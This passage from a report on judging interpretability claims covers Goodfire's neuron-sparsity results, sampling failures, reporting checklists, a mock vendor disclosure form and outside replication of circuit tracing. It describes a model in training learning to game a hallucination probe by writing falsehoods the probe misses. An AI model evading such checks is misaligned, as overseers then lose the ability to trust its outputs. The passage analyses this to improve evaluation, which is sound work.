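| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The number of neurons needed therefore grew more slowly than the models did, but anyone trying to explain an answer has to account for all of those neurons, whatever share of the model they make up. If Cammarata's estimate applied to the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma model needs for a typical token, about 257,000 of them would have one main job, and between 5,700 and 11,400 would do something nobody understands. The neurons with one main job would still interact through far more connections than a person could read. On these figures, Cammarata could be right about individual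 neurons while the whole model remains hard to follow.

The group also recalculated the result for Goodfire's own model. Besides the experts that the router selects, this model has a shared expert that is always on, which Goodfire left untouched and didn't count. Goodfire's published figure of 7.8% comes from keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the selected experts. If the shared expert is counted too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same limit. The published figure is the smallest of the three, though each is correct for the slightly different thing it measures.

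Neurons in experts look selective because they seem to respond to few distinct tokens, but an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it. If a router sends one expert mostly computer code, the top examples for every neuron in that expert will be full of code, whatever the neuron itself does. To test this effect, the group replaced the router with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, and sorted the same tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons then looked almost as selective as before, so the sorting accounted for much of their apparent selectivity. The group hasn't yet run this check on Goodfire's model, and warns that the result may not carry over because that model's routing depends much less on which token it is handling.

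The title *LLMs are not already clean* goes further than this evidence, much as Cammarata's does. The test measured how many neurons a model needs, which can't show whether each neuron has a single function. inneratom-ai says it will test the 90% estimate, the most widely repeated number in the debate, in a separate labelling study. Until somebody publishes such a study, the estimate rests on Goodfire's own audit.

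### Partial support and an unanswered question

Other work from November supports part of Goodfire's case. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that superposition probably occurs in a language model's residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, but not in the neurons of the MLP blocks, which Goodfire studied. She thinks the need to compress information is much greater in the residual stream, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference between features. One of her four reasons is that a Goodfire method for breaking a model into components found fewer active components than neurons. Her argument relies on small models, general principles and this one piece of evidence from Goodfire itself, so it makes the hypothesis more plausible but doesn't test it independently.

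At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. But a neuron that is clear on every token could still have different uses in different texts. For example, one neuron promotes "John" for both a Gospel and a password cracker. This may not matter to someone following one answer, because the context usually shows which use is relevant, but it would matter a lot to someone searching for every case of a dangerous behaviour.

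The choice of text is a more basic issue. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but asks which prompts and documents the results came from. Safety teams want interpretability mainly for behaviour that nobody expected, and a description that works on ordinary web text may fail there. The post suggests several kinds of text to try:

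- patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated process
- nonsense made of random words
- rare tokens that are known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents to which developers gave special weight in training
- jailbreaks and malicious requests

It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Many attractive labels would probably fail this standard. If a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" is active on a question about the Golden Gate Bridge, the reader learns nothing new, even if the label is accurate.

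### Training a model to hallucinate less

Goodfire also claims it can use a model's internal activity to make it hallucinate less. According to Latent Space's summary, the company argues that models have internal signs of uncertainty, which developers can detect and perhaps act on more directly than black-box methods allow.

The training uses a probe, a classifier trained to recognise hallucination from the model's activity. If the probe runs on the model being trained, the model can learn to reduce its penalty by changing its activity so that the probe no longer detects false statements, while still making them. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* explains that Goodfire therefore runs the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The new model's internal changes can't affect what the probe reads in the copy, so it should "hopefully" be easier for the model to stop hallucinating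 than to evade the probe.

This precaution is sensible, but it blocks only one way of evading the probe. The new model still writes the text, and it could learn to write falsehoods in a style that the frozen copy doesn't flag. Tom McGrath of Goodfire argues in the same interview that training will inevitably find ways around attempts to block what it rewards. By that reasoning, an evaluator should assume that the model has partly learned to satisfy the probe, and should check its statements against sources with a method that wasn't used in training.

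A count of hallucinations can also mislead. Suppose a model makes 100 factual statements, of which 20 are false, and after training makes 50, of which 10 are false. Its developer could truthfully announce that it had halved hallucinations, although the error rate is still 20% and the number of correct statements has fallen from 80 to 40. A buyer therefore needs to know the number of correct statements as well as the number of false ones. The buyer also needs results from the same training with a judge that reads only the text, because without them a fall in hallucinations would show that the training worked but not that looking inside the model had helped.

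Goodfire wants to use this approach more broadly. Its *intentional design* compares ordinary training to steering a bus by a fogged-up rear-view mirror, and proposes using interpretability to guide training as it happens. The hallucination work is a useful first case because outsiders can check facts. Showing that the method works for traits such as honesty will be harder, because nobody has an independent list of right answers.

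### Detecting personal data

Goodfire's Mark Bissell described a more ordinary use in his AI Engineer talk *Why you should care about AI interpretability* (2025). The Japanese company Rakuten uses interpretability to detect personal data in several languages. Bissell compared working directly with a model's internals to fine-tuning and to "LLM-as-a-judge" systems, in which a second language model reads each message.

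A paying customer is better evidence of usefulness than a demo, because the customer has its own reasons to care whether the system works. A detector can fairly easily beat a second language model on cost, because it adds almost nothing to the bill when it reads activations the first model has already computed, while the second model has to process the whole message again. Any internal detector has this advantage, including an ordinary classifier trained on raw activations. Such classifiers did well at detection in AxBench, so a buyer should ask how the product compares with them. A detector with a good average across languages could also miss most addresses in one of them.

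Bissell's talk opened with Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude, which has no bearing on how well a detector finds phone numbers.

### A biomarker and a walking wolf

Goodfire has also worked with Prima Mente, a company that builds AI models of biological data, to look for biomarkers of Alzheimer's disease. Researchers study a model that predicts the disease, identify which property of the data it relies on, and propose that property as a biomarker. The Cognitive Revolution says the work suggested a new research direction, and Latent Space mentions "early biomarker discovery". Both descriptions are suitably modest, because a property that a model uses is only a candidate biomarker.

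The candidate biomarker could fail even if the interpretation of the model is flawless. A model may distinguish patients from healthy people in one set of samples because, for example, one clinic stored its blood differently. An accurate explanation of the model would then describe an effect of storage rather than disease. To establish a biomarker, researchers would have to measure it in new patients from other clinics and compare it with existing tests. To credit interpretability with the discovery, they would also have to show that an ordinary statistical search of the same data would have missed it. Goodfire presents finding misleading correlations as one use of its tools, and this may be the more dependable benefit in medicine.

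Some of the company's newer research is presented more like a traditional showcase. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, the company published an animation of a walking wolf beside the activity its method recovered from a vision model. The activity moves just as the wolf does. The programme concludes that the model tracks the animal, its parts and its position in three dimensions.

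The animation alone can't establish that. A walking wolf repeats the same movements every few steps, so the pixels repeat too, and almost any smooth calculation on them will follow the same rhythm. A network with random weights might well produce activity that also appears to walk. To support the stronger conclusion, Goodfire could make the same animation from a random network for comparison, or use the activity alone to predict a leg's position in new videos. Comparing saliency maps with an edge detector's output revealed the same problem.

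### Silico and a changing account of superposition

The same interview advertises a machine-learning research agent, evidently Goodfire's Silico, for $1,000 a month. An agent like this should be easier to evaluate than a feature label, because someone can give it a task and see whether it succeeds. A fair trial would plant faults in several models and give Silico and a general-purpose coding agent the same time and computing power to find them. Both should have access to free interpretability software, or the trial would only show that having tools is better than having none. A buyer would learn more from the number of faults Silico missed, and the number it reported where there were none, than from a striking discovery. The same approach would suit Guide Labs' Clarity platform, and its customers could also reasonably ask for the randomisation test that Guide Labs co-founder Adebayo helped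 to invent.

Customers also have to keep up with changes in the science. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, discusses "breakthrough results in resolving superposition" with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Cammarata now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the standard image model, and that researchers can often study neurons without an SAE. The two positions may be compatible. Balsam expects different parts of a model to need different tools and considers the MLP neurons fairly tractable already. This is consistent with Linsefors's view that superposition is mostly in the residual stream.

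It is better for a company to change its mind in public than to protect its old claims. But the change shows how little "breakthrough" can mean while researchers are still deciding what the field's basic units are. A customer who bought a tool because it untangled superposition should ask whether it still works better than a simpler tool if there was less superposition than first thought.

| Claim | Evidence | Comparison | Limits and outside tests |
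|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% of neuron poles have one main job | Goodfire's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B | 2023 results for other models, using other measures | Cammarata says the figure depends on thresholds; inneratom-ai has announced a test |
| A few neurons do most of the work on each token | 2.9% rise in loss after removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts | The intact model | In four families of dense models, inneratom-ai found that the share needed falls with size but the number rises |
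| Short descriptions predict what neurons do | 95% accuracy in detection; 73% of restorable damage recovered | Random text; the best possible repair | The simulation result covers strong activations only; testingthewaters asks for unusual text |
| Internal signals can reduce hallucination | Training with a probe on a frozen copy of the model | Needs the same training with a judge that reads only text | The model could learn to write falsehoods that the probe misses |
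| Interpretability can detect personal data | Use by Rakuten | A second language model; fine-tuning | A simple classifier on raw activations would have the same cost advantage |
| Interpretability can find biomarkers | Early work with Prima Mente | Needs existing tests and an ordinary statistical search | A candidate has to hold up in new patients from other clinics |
| Silico can do machine-learning research | A product at $1,000 a month | Needs a general-purpose agent with the same tools | A trial with planted faults would count misses and false alarms |

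## Sampling failures and reporting them

To learn how often an interpretability method fails, a team needs cases chosen without regard to their results. In failure sampling, the team draws cases by a fixed random rule and publishes those where the method failed. The failure rate is easy to calculate, but a team can distort it at every step, often unintentionally.

### Drawing the sample

The team starts by listing the population its claim is about. "The features in our SAE" is too vague because it leaves open whether dead features, or features active once in a million tokens, are included. Van der Ben and colleagues required ten activating examples per feature, which excluded 51% of the features in one model. If labels worked for 90% of the remaining features and none of the excluded ones, they would work for only 44% of the total.

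The team then numbers the list and has a computer draw from it at random. Publishing the seed lets anyone with the list repeat the draw, but it doesn't show that the team tried only one seed. Suppose the labels work for 80% of features. A draw of 60 would have about a 3% chance of containing at least 54 successes, which is a success rate of at least 90%. A team that tried 20 seeds would have a 47% chance of finding such a draw, and could then report that rate. To rule this out, the team can publish the numbered list first and then take the seed from something it doesn't control, such as the next national lottery results.

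Before seeing any results, the team also writes down what counts as a success. For a feature label, the rule might be that a person who has read only the label must correctly sort at least 32 of 40 new passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't. The rule should also cover unclear cases. If a team has 54 successes and six failures, then excludes five of the failures as "unclear", its success rate rises from 90% to 98%.

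Raters shouldn't know which cases are real and which are controls, such as random directions or features with another feature's label. Without such controls, the patterns that Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found in BERT's neurons would have looked like a success.

Finally, the team publishes every case it sampled, including the ones where the software crashed. Readers can then dispute individual ratings, apply a stricter rule, or notice that most failures involve, say, Portuguese text.

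### What 60 cases can show

With 54 successes in 60, the best estimate of the success rate is 90%, but the true rate could easily be somewhat higher or lower. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range:

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 60, the interval is (0.932 ± 0.082) / 1.064, or about 80% to 95%. The size of the population hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 60 random features are about as informative about an SAE with 34 million features as about one with 4,000. Narrowing the interval takes many more cases. With four times as many (216 successes in 240), it still runs from 86% to 93%.

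A sample with no failures is easy to misread. If the true failure rate were 5%, a team would still see no failures in 60 draws with probability

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

or nearly one time in 20. "No failures in 60" is therefore compatible with a failure rate close to 5%. A handy approximation is that after *n* draws without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

The same reasoning gives the number of draws a team needs for a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once. For a fault that occurs in 1 case in 1,000, solving 0.999ⁿ = 0.05 gives about 3,000 draws.

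| How often the fault occurs | Chance of seeing it in 60 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 95% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 29,956 |

These figures are correct only if raters recognise every failure they see. If raters miss half of the failures, a team needs about twice as many draws.

### Rare cases that matter

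Random sampling is a poor way to study rare cases, even when those cases are the reason for buying the tool. Suppose a company monitors a million requests a month, of which 100 are attempts to steal data. A random sample of 3,000 requests would most likely contain none. A monitor that never raised an alarm would still be right about 99.99% of all requests.

The remedy is to sample the rare cases separately. The company could test the monitor on 300 attempts, taken from past incidents or written by staff, and on 300 random ordinary requests. Suppose it misses 30 of the attempts (10%) and wrongly flags three of the ordinary requests (1%). The company should report these two rates separately. Because attempts are rare, weighting the rates by share of real traffic gives an overall error rate of about 1%, which hides the 10% miss rate. Adding up the errors gives 33 in 600, or 5.5%, which would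 be the real error rate only if half of all requests were attempts. Staged attempts may also be easier to catch than real ones, so the company should state where its test cases came from.

Some errors also do more harm than others. *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* points out that guidelines for medical AI studies ask for an analysis of errors but don't specify that it should assess their clinical importance. A vendor could likewise list 20 mislabelled features without mentioning that its customers use one of them to detect fraud.

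### Neurons explained and behaviour explained

A random sample of neurons can support a claim about the share of neurons that someone can describe, but not about the share of the model's behaviour that they can explain, because some parts of a network matter much more than others.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) studies a tiny network with eight attention heads, trained to track nested brackets. Switching off the most important head, which counts open brackets, raises the model's loss by 23, while switching off the least important has no measurable effect. A researcher who could explain only the other seven heads could truthfully report having explained 88% of the heads without explaining the most important one.

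Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neurons, heads and layers aren't natural units of a network in any case. They define understanding partly as the ability to predict what a network will do, even on arbitrary inputs. That suggests measuring behaviour directly, and a survey of the field from November 2026 proposes several ways to do it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define the *behavioural coverage* of a set of components as

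coverage = the share of prompts on which replacing the components' activity changes the model's performance by at least τ

where τ is the smallest change that counts. This is easy to compute but generous. Components that do a tenth of the work on every prompt could score 100% if τ is small. A stricter measure in the same survey, *sufficiency*, leaves only the named components working normally, replaces everything else with reference values, and records how much of the performance remains. If the full model gets 90 answers right and the reduced one gets 63, sufficiency is 63/90 = 70%.

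A third measure tests people:

explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If people predict the model's answers correctly 70% of the time with a set of labels and 68% of the time without them, the labels improve their accuracy by two percentage points, regardless of how many neurons the labels cover.

### An audit of causal claims

Lin and Liu (May 2026) proposed in *Position* that interpretability papers disclose their *identification assumptions*, the conditions that must hold for an experiment to support a causal claim. Suppose researchers copy some of a model's activity from one prompt to another, the model's answer changes, and they conclude that this activity controls the answer. They are assuming, among other things, that copying the activity didn't switch on a pathway that is normally inactive. They can't test that assumption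 by looking at the size of the effect, since such a pathway could produce a large effect too.

Makelov and colleagues found a related problem in 2024. Changing a model's activity in what seemed to be the right direction had the expected effect, but so did activating a second direction at right angles to it. Lin and Liu argue that researchers usually discover such problems one at a time, after publication, when readers could have known what to check from a list of assumptions.

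To see how common such lists were, they coded ten well-known papers on four questions. They also had two people independently code 30 papers. The last column gives the share of those 30 papers on which the two coders agreed, followed by Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

| Question | Results for the ten papers | Agreement on 30 papers |
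|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim does the abstract make? | 0 causal with a stated basis; 2 causal without one; 8 implicitly causal; 0 association only | 80% (0.56) |
| Does the main text state the identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section; 6 partly; 4 not at all | 57% (0.26) |
| Could a test in the paper have falsified the causal claim? | 0 yes; 3 sensitivity analysis only; 7 no | 77% (0.52) |
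| Does a score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, stand in for the assumptions? | 5 yes; 3 partly; 2 no | 77% (0.43) |

Anthropic's two main SAE papers, *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity*, got the least favourable code on the last three questions. The two papers that clearly separated scores from assumptions were written to show how such scores can fail.

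The audit has weaknesses common in small studies by researchers arguing for a position. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, used a single coder, and state that the results aren't estimates for the whole field. They report that none of the 30 papers has a dedicated section on assumptions, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they couldn't tell what the main text contains. The number of papers that used a score in place of assumptions was 19 or 26, depending on how they settled disagreements. They also describe *Towards Monosemanticity* as a study of GPT-2, but it used a much smaller model.

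Readers can find these weaknesses, though, because Lin and Liu published their coding rules, the evidence for each paper and both coders' answers. For a further check, they drew 20 papers at random and published the seed, and one of them recoded the papers without seeing the earlier codes. The low agreement about assumptions suggests that readers can't easily tell whether a paper has stated any.

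They recommend that a paper state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, and that it name the strategy supporting the claim. They also want the paper to list its assumptions in a numbered section, test at least one or state what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. They accept that such sections could become boilerplate, and ask reviewers to distinguish real tests from perfunctory ones. A vendor's equivalent would be short. For example, a company that claims a feature controls whether a model gives medical advice can state that it assumes the feature has the same role in languages it didn't test.

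### Pass marks set before the results

McCann's bracket study is also a rare case of an interpretability project with numerical pass marks fixed in advance. The aim was a complete description of the small model, and the description had to pass four tests:

- Its outputs had to be almost identical to the model's, with an average divergence below 0.0001.
- Its weights had to match the model's to within a mean squared error of 0.001, after allowing for rearrangements that make no difference to the output.
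- Its predictions of what happens when someone alters one component had to correlate above 0.99 with the measured effects.
- Its predictions of the damage from removing one component had to meet the same standard.

The first test failed narrowly, at 1.74 times the permitted divergence. Because the test had a pass mark, readers know how far the description fell short. Without one, McCann could have just called the outputs "nearly identical".

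The other three tests passed, but McCann explains that this means very little. The final description came from the trained model's own weights, so it matched them automatically. The method for predicting effects was mathematically guaranteed to agree with the measurements. When McCann applied the same tests to copies of the model trained from different random seeds, where failure was possible, all three failed, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69.

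The project also changed after the plan was written. The original method for predicting effects did badly, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five models, so McCann replaced it. The description was originally planned as a program written independently of the trained weights, but the final program was built from them. McCann had reasons for both changes and reports them, but together they made demanding tests trivial while the pass thresholds stayed the same. A team therefore has to specify the method and the cases in advance, as well as the threshold, and should record every later change beside the result it affected.

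### Cherry-picking and a shared record of claims

Barez and colleagues list cherry-picking among the main problems with how the field evaluates its work. They write that papers often report carefully selected examples, a narrow range of data, or the abilities on which a method does well, and may leave out negative results, failures and coverage statistics. Readers then can't judge whether a new method is better than existing ones. They list missing baselines as a separate problem.

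They propose a five-step procedure. Researchers define the model and behaviour they are studying and what would count as success, choose baselines, apply the method with varied seeds and settings, and measure the results on five dimensions. These are whether the method credits the right components, how much of the behaviour those components explain, whether the findings are stable, whether the components cause the behaviour, and whether people can use the explanation. Finally, researchers report the results on all five dimensions, along with failures, unexplained behaviour and comparisons with the baselines.

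The survey doesn't require random sampling, so a team could apply all five steps to a behaviour chosen to suit the method. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may be arbitrary and that the full procedure could require too many resources for large studies.

They also cite *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, June 2026), which proposes a shared record of claims. The two papers share several authors, including Barez and Lan, so the citation isn't an independent endorsement. Lan and colleagues begin with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made them impossible to compare.

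They want a public platform where researchers can post failed replications, negative results and small corrections that would never make a paper. These are now scattered across forum posts, chat servers and private messages. The platform would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, and warn everyone following the claim if one turns out to be false. With such a record, anyone citing the InceptionV1 car circuit would have seen that the claim rested on a single example.

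One proposed guideline addresses cherry-picking directly: "Evaluate on random or full data slices and report negative cases". But the platform has no users yet, and Lan and colleagues concede that it depends on people taking part. A company might also hesitate to post failures that its competitors could quote.

Even a detailed record may leave out how researchers chose their data. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) used human experts and an AI agent to examine 30 pieces of interpretability research by rerunning the code. More than 90% had at least one problem with reproducibility, and 80% had at least one inconsistency, for example between the results and the conclusions. One report gave a correlation of 0.66, but the rerun produced 0.72 because the original had used only a subset of the examples, a detail missing from the report. However, AI agents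 had produced 20 of the 30 pieces, so the failure rates don't describe published human research.

### Reporting checklists from medicine and machine learning

Medical researchers have been working on selective reporting for much longer. CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials, first appeared in 1996. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) extended it to CONSORT-AI by adding 14 items for trials of AI systems.

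Much of the original checklist would suit an interpretability claim with little change. A trial report has to define its prespecified outcomes, explain any later changes to them, state who was blinded, give reasons for exclusions, include the denominator for every analysis, and distinguish planned analyses from exploratory ones. The AI items include the version of the algorithm and an analysis of its errors. Researchers who haven't done an error analysis must justify the omission.

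*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist of 32 items in eight groups for research that uses a machine-learning model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Several items concern the step that interpretability papers most often skip, connecting the cases examined to the cases the claim is about. Under these items, researchers state the population their claim is about, the set they sampled from, and why that set represents the population. They also list any exclusions, with reasons.

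REFORMS is better suited to prevalence claims, such as "90% of our labels are accurate". CONSORT-AI fits usefulness claims, such as "auditors find more faults with our tool", because these require comparing people who have the tool with people who don't. Neither checklist was designed for interpretability. Kapoor and colleagues exclude papers that mainly introduce new machine-learning methods from the scope of REFORMS, though they think parts of the checklist could still help with such papers.

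### Whether checklists change behaviour

The evidence is moderately encouraging for items that researchers can complete by adding a sentence, and weaker for items that require extra work.

*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 65 trials published after the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline appeared. The ten that reported using it included a median of 96% of the required items, compared with 84% for the 41 that mentioned no guideline. Careful researchers may be more likely to use a checklist, so the difference doesn't show that the checklist improved reporting. Only three of the 52 journals required or recommended CONSORT-AI. Across all the trials, 77% met the item on error analysis, but only 42% stated whether others could access the system or its code, and 20% stated which version they had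 tested.

*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, October 2026) examined 74 reports of trials of generative AI in medicine, with less encouraging results. The nine that cited CONSORT-AI fully reported 64.0% of the applicable items, compared with 46.6% for the rest. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the nine were clearly better on only two items, access to the system and how people interacted with it. Only 36.5% of all the reports fully described an error analysis, and citing the checklist made no detectable difference. Ko and colleagues counted an item as reported only if the trial met every part of it, which is probably one reason their figures are lower than Martindale's.

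The item on poor-quality input data shows how a checklist can go wrong. At the meeting that settled CONSORT-AI, 77% voted to include it, short of the required 80%. A reworded version passed with 97%. In the 2026 review, none of the 72 reports to which it applied fully met it. Ko and colleagues think the item was written for scans and other data that researchers can check in advance, and doesn't fit text that a user types during the trial. An interpretability checklist written for SAEs would have the same problem if researchers went back to analyzing neurons.

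Some researchers also complete a checklist without following it. Journals often ask only for the page on which each item appears. *Linear regression reporting practices for health researchers, a cross-sectional meta-research study* reports that Blanco and colleagues checked 12 randomly chosen trials from three journals and found that one trial fully followed CONSORT. Advance plans need checking too. *Text classification models for assessing the completeness of randomized controlled trial publications* cites surveys suggesting that most trials changed, added or dropped at least one main outcome.

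A form for interpretability vendors should ask for numbers and lists of cases where possible, since these are harder to fake with a vague sentence. Someone outside the company must also be able to check them.

### Cost, secrecy and exploration

A company that has raised millions of dollars can afford to check a sample of labels, though vendors could object that these checks are too expensive. If a rater needs ten minutes per case, two raters can each judge 60 features and 60 controls in a total of 40 hours. By comparison, Bai and colleagues found that a human expert took 2.2 hours on average to check one piece of research by rerunning it. Looking for a 1-in-1,000 fault in 3,000 cases would take the two raters a total of 1,000 hours, but a language model could do most of that work, with people checking a random sample of it. A small company can also make a smaller claim, such as "We found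 a feature that tracks refunds," which needs one well-tested example and no survey of the other features.

Trade secrets are a better reason to withhold a model's weights than to withhold a failure rate. CONSORT-AI sensibly asks researchers to state whether and on what terms others can access the system, but doesn't require them to release it. A competitor learns very little from knowing that a company examined 60 features and six labels failed. If the failed cases contain customers' messages or reveal how the product works, the company can paraphrase the messages and let an outside checker see the originals. If it won't disclose how many cases it examined, readers should treat its successes as evidence only that such cases exist.

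Researchers might worry more about exploration, because many good findings begin when somebody notices something odd, and requiring a plan for every experiment would make such findings rarer. Lan and colleagues answer that standards should be minimal and open to revision, and that the community should drop any that turn out to be arbitrary. The medical rule is simpler. Researchers can explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory. A team can browse half of its features freely, form a hypothesis, and test it on a random sample from the other half. Pass marks can even help with discovery. McCann credits several of the project's most useful results to tests that failed too clearly to explain away.

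### A one-page disclosure form

The form below is for Quillmark, an invented product that labels the features of a bank's customer-service model.

| Item | Vendor's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Quillmark correctly labels 90% of the commonly active features in the bank's chat model. |
| Kind of claim | Prevalence |
| Population | 41,200 features from one SAE at layer 18, each active at least 100 times in 50 million tokens of customer chat from June 2026 |
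| Left out | 24,336 features: 15,100 never active and 9,236 active fewer than 100 times |
| Sample | 60 features. We published the numbered list on 1 September and took the seed from the national lottery draw on 5 September. |
| Pass rule (fixed 1 September) | Two raters read only the label and sort 40 new passages: 20 that activate the feature and 20 similar ones that don't. Both must get at least 32 right. |
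| Raters and controls | Two paid contractors. We mixed in 60 features with the wrong labels and didn't tell the raters which they were. |
| Result | 54 of 60 passed (90%; 95% interval 80% to 95%). One of the 60 controls passed. |
| Simple alternative | Labels for 60 random neurons, tested the same way: 47 passed (78%; 66% to 87%) |
| Failures | Four of the six failed labels were for features active mainly on text in languages other than English. |
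| Rare, important cases | 60 staged attempts to get another customer's details. The features labelled as relevant missed 19 (32%; 21% to 44%). |
| Behaviour explained | Not measured |
| Assumptions | June's conversations are typical of later ones. |
| Earlier attempts | Two earlier versions, tested on other features: 71% and 83% passed |
| Changes after 1 September | None |
| Published | All 240 cases, with labels and results. Paraphrases replace customers' messages. |
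| Withheld | SAE weights and labelling instructions. An outside checker can run both on our computers. |

The 90% claim still holds, but a buyer who reads the whole form will learn much more. The sample excludes more than a third of the SAE's features. If none of the excluded features had a correct label, the rate for the whole SAE would be about 57%. Quillmark's lead over plain neuron labels is 12 percentage points, which could be chance in samples this small (*p* ≈ 0.08), so the vendor can't yet claim that its labels are better. A bank that wanted help browsing the model might still be satisfied, but a bank that wanted to catch data theft would see that the relevant features missed nearly a third of the staged attempts.

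## Checks by outside parties

Quillmark supplies every entry in its disclosure form, so a buyer who wants independent confirmation needs someone else to check the entries. The problems that person can find depend mainly on what the vendor lets them use.

### What each level of access can catch

| Access | A false claim it would catch | A false claim it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published text | "90% of all our features have correct labels", when the test excluded a third of them | "54 of 60 labels passed", when only 40 did |
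| An interface to the tool | "This feature responds to refund requests", when it is inactive on "I want my money back" | "Most features are this clear", when the vendor chose which features the interface offers |
| Open weights and code | "90% of labels are correct", when a new random sample gives 60% | "We ran this test once", when the vendor tried 20 seeds |
| Full records of what the vendor tried | "We fixed the pass mark beforehand", when somebody lowered it after seeing the results | Anything the vendor kept out of the records |

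Outside parties can catch many overstatements by comparing a paper's headline with its contents. But the text can't show that the reported results happened, and Hinns and colleagues found that explanations alone almost never reveal cherry-picking. Honest papers can also leave out what a checker needs. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), a study of models with planted quirks, presented its interpretability results as graphs without full tables of numbers. For a follow-up, *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers had to rerun the tests to get their own numbers.

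An interface lets an outsider try inputs that the vendor didn't choose. This is a good way to find labels that are too broad or too narrow, and steering that damages the model's other abilities. But the outsider has to trust that customers will get the same model they tested.

Open weights are usually more useful than the vendor's records for checking a prevalence claim, because an outsider can draw a new random sample that doesn't depend on what the vendor tried before. The outsider can also run the random baselines and simple alternatives that the vendor skipped. The group inneratom-ai could recalculate Goodfire's sparsity figure only because anyone can download the model.

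Records matter when a claim is about how a team searched for its examples, such as how many prompts it tried before it found a good one. A careful auditor would compare those records with something the vendor has less reason to edit, such as its bills for computing time.

### Repeating circuit tracing on other models

Anthropic published its method for building attribution graphs in 2025 but kept Claude's weights private, so outsiders could use the method only on other models. Such work tests whether the method works when other researchers use it, but it can't confirm or refute what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude.

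Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used GPT-2 Small and a task whose mechanism researchers already partly understood. The model should complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had shown in 2023 that certain neurons lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise the scores of later years.

Goodfire trained a substitute network with 589,824 features and built an attribution graph for this one prompt, using its own version of Anthropic's procedure. It took the 16 most influential features for each of the ten most likely answers, then hand-picked those with particularly clear or interesting interpretations. For each one, it calculated how strongly the feature promoted every possible answer as the starting year varied across the century.

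The broad result matched. The most influential group of features promoted larger numbers, and some of the patterns resembled those of the known neurons. But the details often didn't match. The leading feature promoted large numbers rather than comparing two years. Its effect on the answer hardly depended on the starting year, and it could promote 62 for a war that began in 1790. "Greater than" still looks like a good label from its top-activating examples, which were late years in passages full of dates, including one in Roman numerals. Another feature affected the answer only when the starting year was 11, the year in the prompt that Goodfire had used to find it. A third was fairly influential but promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

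Goodfire reports these differences and still concludes that the results "replicate and validate" the method's ability to find interesting structure. That conclusion is fair if "interesting structure" means features related to numbers, but it would be too generous as a claim that the method recovered the known mechanism. Goodfire calculated each feature's direct contribution to the answer, which is weaker evidence than switching the feature off and seeing whether the answer changes. Goodfire also suggests that choosing features from several prompts might have given a cleaner circuit.

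A January 2026 study by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce came closer to the original result, although it used a different model and different units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced the answer through ordinary neurons, with no substitute network. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into the six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had described: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

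The researchers then multiplied each group's activity by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. For the "state" group, the top answer stayed the same.

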